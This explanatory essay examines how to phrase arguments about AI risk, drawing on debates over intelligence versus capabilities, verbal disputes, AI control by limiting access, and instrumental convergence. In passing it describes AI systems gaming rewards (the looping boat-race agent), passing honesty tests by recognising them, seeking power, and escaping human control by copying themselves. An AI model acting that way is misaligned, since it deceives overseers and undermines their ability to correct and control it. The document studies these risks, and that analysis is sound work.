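Other capabilities unexpectedly improved together. Models trained to reason step by step got better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at modelling other minds, which is much closer to manipulation. This supports Krakovna's answer about deception, although Zhou and colleagues had only about 300 questions on modelling minds and advise caution. Their results give less support to her expectation that everything improves with scale, since further enlarging the largest models seemed to add little.

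Researchers also disagree about how many separate abilities lie behind the scores. The ADeLe Team, which includes the people behind the *Nature* study, lists earlier analyses that found one, two or three factors. It attributes the differing results to narrow tests and the changing set of models. These analyses look for differences between models, so an ability won't appear as a factor if every model in the sample is equally good at it.

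However, an uneven profile doesn't refute the correlation the risk argument depends on. A child may always be better at reading than arithmetic and still improve at both every year. In the *Nature* study, the oldest models had very low abilities and OpenAI's o1 was among the best. Much stronger models have come out since, so the study is better evidence of how abilities are related than of their current levels. The reasonable reply to "build only the safe ones" is that developers sometimes can, but they have to test for the capabilities they meant to leave out.

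### "It can't learn anything new"

A list of what a system can do now leaves out what it could learn to do. François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks the word "intelligence" should refer to this ability to learn, and defines it as efficiency in acquiring new skills. With enough training data, a developer can make a system skilled at almost any one task, so skill alone is weak evidence of how well the system would cope with something unfamiliar.

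Chollet helped create the ARC-AGI tests to measure this. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest version, a collection of simple video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players aren't told the rules or the aim, and have to work them out by pressing buttons and seeing what happens. People can solve all the games, but in March 2026 the leading AI models scored below 1%.

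That score is easy to misread, because the test rewards efficiency. According to *Schema* (2026), each level an AI completes is scored by dividing the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% of the credit for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and an AI gets only a small bonus for using fewer actions than the person. A score below 1% could therefore mean that a model was failing levels, or that it was finishing them but using far more actions than a person.

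The figure also dates from March 2026, and AI has improved too quickly since then for it to describe current models. A high score also wouldn't prove that a model is good at learning in general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers' training data covered its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code for the puzzles' colours in its reasoning without being given it. The foundation has since tried to make its hidden games differ more from the public ones, but anyone who cites a high score as proof of general learning ability should mention this problem.

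Krakovna's wording can accommodate Chollet's point, because learning is also something a system can do under stated conditions. A speaker can add "learning an unfamiliar task in a few attempts, without instructions" to the list, because an evaluator who tests only a model's present hacking skills could miss those it would pick up after release. But slow learning is not much reassurance, because a system that needed a million practice runs to become an expert hacker still has the skill, and its developer can copy it.

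Richard Ngo's view is harder to accommodate. Ngo, an AI safety researcher, would like to define intelligence by the processes inside a system, such as planning and abstraction. He thinks it made sense to start with definitions based on behaviour, like Legg and Hutter's, when people were more reluctant to discuss superintelligence. But he would now prefer a definition based on process, even if it ranked every possible agent in the same order as a behavioural one, because it would give more insight into how such systems think.

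The person he was discussing this with had a different reason. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, then more of it is an advantage by definition. Yet in some situations an agent does better if it can prove that it is less clever, because others will trust it more. Krakovna's second premise has the same problem, because "more capable systems will win" is nearly true by definition if "capable" means "able to win". A speaker can avoid this by naming separately measurable capabilities, such as planning and persuasion, and then arguing that they lead to control.

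Ngo's preference matters most for predicting what a system will do, since behaviour is enough to support a claim about what it can already do. Two systems might pass every honesty test so far, one because it tells the truth and the other because it recognises tests. Their behaviour would look the same, so an evaluator would have to look inside them or invent a better test to tell them apart.

### "A robot arm's strength is a capability too"

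One commenter pointed out that "capabilities" covers too much. The strength of a robot arm is a capability, but the central problems of AI risk concern minds. The commenter suggested using several phrases, including "capabilities", "intelligence", "cognitive ability" and "general problem-solving ability". "Cognitive ability" helps explain why planning, research and persuasion often go together. Varying the phrase also helps listeners notice confusion when a claim makes sense in one wording but not in another.

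Legg and Hutter's definition handles the robot arm differently, by treating an agent's body as part of the environment. The agent only sends instructions, so physical strength doesn't count towards its intelligence. Ngo made the same exclusion clearer by adding the word "cognitive" to his version of the definition.

Krakovna's single substitution is easier to remember than a set of alternatives, and it keeps out the associations she wanted to avoid. If a speaker still uses "intelligence" as one of several terms, the conversation can turn to consciousness the first time the word comes up. Switching between terms can also mislead readers, who may assume that two phrases refer to different things. This matters a great deal in a law or a technical paper, but less in a conversation, where the listener can ask.

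The most enthusiastic comment favoured dropping "intelligence" because this avoids arguments about whether a machine is conscious: "robot tigers tear you up just as well as real tigers do". The commenter thought some people in the humanities resist the word because they hear scientists praising their own kind of intelligence. The commenter imagined a poet of unmatched sensitivity who was in Hiroshima when the atomic bomb fell, and said the physicists' intelligence was not superior to the poet's but was clearly more dangerous. The commenter added that a con man's social intelligence is dangerous too.

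The tiger is a good answer to someone who thinks only a conscious machine could hurt people. But a tiger is dangerous largely because of its strength and claws, so the example may leave listeners worrying about robots, which the other commenter wanted to prevent. Robots are still relevant to the argument, because an AI system that could use robots to run power stations and chip factories would depend less on people. For the main claim, "cognitive capabilities" is a good compromise because it leaves out the robot arm and avoids the word "intelligence". A speaker can follow it with the same list of examples.

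## Telling a dispute about words from a dispute about risk

Krakovna bases her recommended wording on her own conversations. It may have helped in those and still not help two people who really disagree about whether AI is dangerous. People can test whether their dispute is about the word "intelligence" or about risk by avoiding the word for a while and seeing whether they still disagree.

### Barring the word

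Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, described this technique in "Taboo Your Words" (2008). The name comes from a party game in which players describe something without using the obvious words. His example is the question of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. If neither person can use the word "sound", the one who said yes says that the tree makes the air vibrate, and the one who said no says that nobody hears it. Each accepts what the other says, so they have nothing left to argue about.

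Chalmers gave a more careful version, the method of elimination, in "Verbal Disputes" (2011). The two sides stop using the disputed word and look for a part of the original dispute that they can state without it and still disagree about. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word; otherwise it was probably verbal. Chalmers makes an exception for words, perhaps including "conscious", that are so basic that the two sides have no simpler words for restating the disagreement.

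Suppose Ana says that AI will soon be more intelligent than people, and Ben says that no machine can be intelligent. They agree to stop using "intelligent", and also "smart", "mind" and "understand", since Ben could object to any of those in the same way. Ana now says that within ten years an AI system will run a large company better than any human executive. Ben might reply that it probably will, but that it won't feel anything while doing so. Then he accepts her prediction, and they were arguing about the word. Or he might reply that the company would go bankrupt the first time the market changed. Then they still disagree, and the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do.

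Once a real disagreement remains, four questions help to locate it:

1. **What must the system be able to do?** For example, it may have to hack into data centres or persuade officials.
2. **When could someone build it?** Two people can agree that a system would be dangerous and expect it 50 years apart.
3. **Would it do it?** It might pursue a goal of its own that conflicts with what people want, or someone might tell it to cause harm.
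4. **Could people stop it?** This depends on what the system can reach, who is watching it and how quickly they can act.

The order of the questions matters because each one assumes the answers to the earlier ones. If Ana is imagining a system that can copy itself across the internet and Ben is imagining a better chatbot, they will disagree about whether people could stop "it", even if they would agree about each system separately.

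### People who also reject "intelligence" but expect to keep control

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are a good test of Krakovna's advice because they dislike the word "intelligence" at least as much as she does. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call "intelligence" and "superintelligence" slippery concepts that have made it harder to think about advanced AI. Yet they conclude that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their argument has five steps.

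1. Intelligence is not well defined, especially when comparing species, and nobody can measure it on a single scale.
2. The property that matters is power. Modern humans differ little from their distant ancestors in biology, but they have far more power because of their knowledge and tools.
3. The fear of superintelligence is therefore a fear about a chain of causes. Growing capabilities give AI systems more power, and with enough power they escape human control.
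4. Capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. People can still break the chain by keeping capable systems from gaining much power, or by making sure that powerful systems don't act against human interests.
5. People who worry about superintelligence are pessimistic about limiting AI's power, so they concentrate on making powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor think that limiting its power is the more promising approach.

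Most of their case rests on the fifth step, which they support with methods engineers already use to limit what a machine can do. In computer security, the principle of "least privilege" gives each program access only to what it needs for its task, so an AI system that books flights would have no access to payroll records. After automated trading played a suspected part in the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, regulators added circuit breakers that halt trading. Companies can audit a system before they use it and monitor it afterwards, without having a person approve every action.

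Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to hand over important decisions slowly. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. They reply that nobody would give such a system that much access. If a robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal when told to fetch paperclips quickly, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

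Finally, they doubt that AI will be much more capable than people *who are using AI*. They accept that computers are far better than humans at chess, but think few real tasks are like chess. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Their answers to the four questions show where they disagree with Krakovna. On the first, they agree that AI will become very capable, with persuasion as the main exception. She lists manipulation among the dangerous capabilities, but they expect AI to be only about as good at it as trained humans.

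On the second, they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, mainly because people are slow to adopt new technology. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, since factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. This forecast is about when people will use powerful AI, so Krakovna's first premise, which is about when such AI will exist, could still be true.

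On the third, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" in an unusual sense. They think further research could show that the risk of AI pursuing disastrous goals is zero, much as more measurements settled whether the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, but until the measurements came in, 2% was the right number to plan with. Likewise, the possibility that research will rule out the risk from AI doesn't make that risk small today.

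The two sides differ most on the fourth question. Krakovna's second premise is that generally capable systems are likely to overpower humans. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent this by controlling what the systems are connected to and allowed to do. Neither side needs the word "intelligence" to state its position, so the disagreement is real by Chalmers's test.

### What the replies get right

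Some of the later argument over the essay looks like a dispute about words. Scott Alexander, a coauthor of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, objected to the claim that people are already close to the limit at forecasting. Evolution on the African savanna never selected for accurate election forecasts, he argued, so he saw no reason to think human brains had reached the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They said they had used "human ability" to mean what trained teams can do with good data and computers, and had never claimed that brains were optimal. They added that after several readings they still couldn't tell where they and Alexander disagreed.

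Barring the phrase "human ability" would help here. The two sides could instead ask whether an AI system working alone in 2030 will forecast elections much more accurately than a trained team with polling data and simple software. Alexander might say yes and Narayanan and Kapoor might say no, and they could check in 2030 who was right.

A comparison between AI and people using AI should specify the software, because a team that may use the best AI can always copy its answer. In a 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that the comparison is true almost by construction, since every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement on the human side. The objection is a good one, and chess shows why it matters for control. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a person paired with a chess computer can hardly do better than defer to it. A person who defers never plays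 worse than the computer, but isn't really in charge of the moves. Elsewhere in the essay they warn that a human who has to approve every decision may become a rubber stamp.

The same reply argues that recent results are already undermining the two predictions. On forecasting, it cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had passed the median member of the public and projected that they would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. That would seriously weaken the prediction, although matching the best forecasters is not the same as clearly beating them. On persuasion, oliviahelens cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than humans in one-on-one debates. This is weaker evidence, because people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already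 made this objection to earlier tests, in which people could lose at most a £20 bonus that would go to charity.

The reply also points out that the American armed forces already use AI widely, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that organisations give AI important work only after long testing. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. That is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but it leaves a large gap in an argument that people will keep control of AI, because armies give their systems weapons and have strong reasons to act before a rival does.

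Other people disagree about the second question. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, argues that nobody can treat AI as a normal technology if it advances as far as he expects (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*). Narayanan and Kapoor would disagree. In their restatement, they say that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because the limits on AI's power mostly lie outside the AI, and a system can't remove them by improving its own design. METR's time horizons are therefore evidence on a question that Narayanan and Kapoor don't think decides the matter.

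They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself recursively. At the time, they were confident that AI developers were nowhere near that point. The footnote is more important now than it was in 2025, because AI help is estimated to have roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, though this doesn't establish that a system can improve itself without people.

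Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that power comes more from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together than from brilliant scheming. For example, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government he leads legitimate. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. It also suggests that AI could gain power if people came to trust it and put it in charge, which better computer security wouldn't prevent.

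### The missing premise about goals

Being able to do harm doesn't give a system a motive to do it. A surgeon knows how to kill a patient, for example, but people still agree to surgery. In her two-part argument, Krakovna goes from "generally capable" to "likely to overpower humans" without explaining why a system would try, which is the point Yann LeCun disputes.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) breaks down the case LeCun made on the Lex Fridman podcast in 2024. He argued that a desire to dominate is hardwired into social species such as ours, but that people have no significant incentive to build it into AI and have good reasons to make AI submissive. He added that developers could include explicit guardrails, such as an instruction to obey humans, and strengthen them gradually, starting with systems about as smart as a cat.

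LeCun is right that a machine needn't inherit the urges of a social animal. But he was describing "objective-driven" AI, a design he favours, and he said that large language models are not controllable in this way. His reassurance therefore depends on developers switching from the systems they now sell to a different kind.

The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with no desire to dominate might still seek power as a means to its other goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much of this idea holds up when stated precisely. He represents an agent's goals by a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and assumes the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. He represents complete ignorance of the agent's goals by treating the utility function as random, with no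 outcome more likely than another to get a high number.

A simplified example shows how this can predict anything. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, A, B and C. One option lets the agent choose later between A and B, and the other leads straight to C. Each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the chance that it takes the first option is

$$P(\text{A or B is the favourite}) = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

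If the first option kept 99 of 100 outcomes open, the chance would be 99%. So an agent with unknown goals will usually prefer the option that gives it the ability to bring about more outcomes, and that ability is a reasonable meaning of "power".

But if one option keeps A and B open and the other keeps C and D open, the chance is 50%, and we learn nothing. Real choices are often like this. Whether a bank or a laboratory gives an agent more power depends on whether it wants to buy things or discover them. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank all of an agent's options without some information about what the agent wants. He thinks the idea contains some truth and is most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would give them both the bank and the laboratory.

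Developers don't choose goals at random either, as Garfinkel's example of aeroplane windows illustrates. Tarsney says that the argument for catastrophe needs two more premises. The first is that developers will find it hard to be confident, before they release an agent, that they have trained out its tendency to seek power. The second is that an agent with superhuman capabilities that values power would endanger humanity. He is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, because aligning AI may turn out not to be very hard.

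So Krakovna's argument needs a third premise, such as "At least one of these systems will pursue a goal for which power over people is useful, and its developers won't correct this in time." LeCun could accept that generally capable systems are coming and still reject the conclusion by denying this premise.

Krakovna holds such a premise herself. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, which appears to date from around 2023, she said she mainly worries about misaligned power-seeking. She put the chance that AI causes human extinction over the next 15 years at around 10%. About 60% of her view rested on conceptual arguments and 40% on examples from real systems.

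Krakovna considered the evidence strong for specification gaming, in which a system does what its instructions literally reward instead of what its designers wanted. She counted more than 70 examples. In one, a program learned to circle forever in a boat-racing game, hitting the same targets, because that scored more points than finishing the race. She found weaker evidence for goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal there. The examples showed that systems behaved as if they had the wrong goal, but not that they actually had one.

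Krakovna's argument relied most on claims about power-seeking and goal-directedness, where the evidence was weakest. She called the evidence for power-seeking quite uncertain and the theoretical arguments for goal-directedness inconclusive. She saw no convincing evidence that language models were goal-directed, and she thought the systems of the time weren't goal-directed enough to demonstrate power-seeking at all. Models have changed a great deal since then, and one that finishes a 27-hour software task has to keep working towards an aim for a long time, even if someone else chose the aim. But that doesn't show that the model has any goal after the task is over, so her uncertainty is still reasonable.

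LeCun and Krakovna are therefore closer on the third question than one would expect from their conclusions. He is confident that people won't build systems that seek power, while she thinks they might. Someone who puts the chance at 10% can still think that things will probably turn out well.

A person can also supply the motive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish an AI with dangerous goals from people misusing AI and from competing companies deploying it carelessly. They point out that misuse can begin with a system working exactly as its user intends. LeCun's point about the desire to dominate doesn't address misuse, since some humans certainly have that desire. His response to misuse would fall under the fourth question, because he expects good AI systems to defend people against bad ones.

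### How often do experts disagree about definitions?

Koçak and colleagues also tried to measure what experts disagree about. They took almost every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026 and used language models to summarise what each guest said about AI's effects on people. Two models independently broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. Two doctoral students checked 200 of these chains of reasoning, and both accepted 196 without reservation.

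The models compared 9,182 pairs of conclusions about existential risk, each with one optimistic and one pessimistic conclusion. They first checked whether one person could consistently hold both, and found that nobody could in 7,526 pairs (82%). They then searched for the premises that conflicted and separated root differences from those that would disappear if the two guests resolved a root difference.

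| Type of difference | Example | Share of root differences | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Can good AI systems stop rogue ones? | 40% | 29% |
| Forecast | Will AI improve gradually? | 26% | 11% |
| Factual | What can today's systems do? | 19% | 39% |
| Evaluative | How much proof should we demand? | 11% | 17% |
| Definitional | What counts as superintelligence? | 4% | 5% |

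Definitions account for only about 4% of the root differences. Most of the rest concern how AI works and what will happen, as in the cases above. Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. They found three root differences that would remain if the two men changed their vocabulary: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good systems could undo the damage from rogue ones, and whether we can learn anything from the history of successful countermeasures about a disaster that allows no second chance.

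This is a reason not to expect too much from Krakovna's substitution, but the study probably undercounts verbal disputes. The first step removed the 18% of pairs whose conclusions were compatible, and people who only *seem* to disagree are most likely to be in those pairs. The summaries may also have cleared up confusions that would have disrupted a live conversation. The models also had to infer about 40% of the definitional premises, because the guests never stated them.

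The podcast's guests are also mostly experts and people close to the field, whereas Krakovna is concerned with anyone who hears "intelligence" and thinks of consciousness. They might well disagree about definitions more often. For comparison, when the guests discussed whether AI companions are good for human relationships, definitions made up about 10% of the root differences, because the speakers disagreed about what counts as a real connection. That part of the study was small, so the figure is uncertain.

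The name given to a machine can affect how people without technical training judge it. In two studies with 397 and 622 people, reported in "Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!" (2022), Markus Langer and colleagues varied the term for an automated decision-making system. The term changed how complex people thought such systems were and how much they trusted them. But Langer and colleagues compared names for a system, such as "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence", and did not test "capabilities" against "intelligence".

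Researchers could test Krakovna's advice directly with an inexpensive survey. They would give a few hundred people the same short argument for AI risk, changing only one phrase. One group would read "more intelligent than humans", a second "more capable than humans at planning, research and persuasion", and a third "more intelligent than humans at planning, research and persuasion". Everyone would then write down their main objection, and the researchers would count how many people in each group mention consciousness or "real" intelligence. The third group would help them tell whether any drop in these objections came from the word "capable" or from the list of examples.
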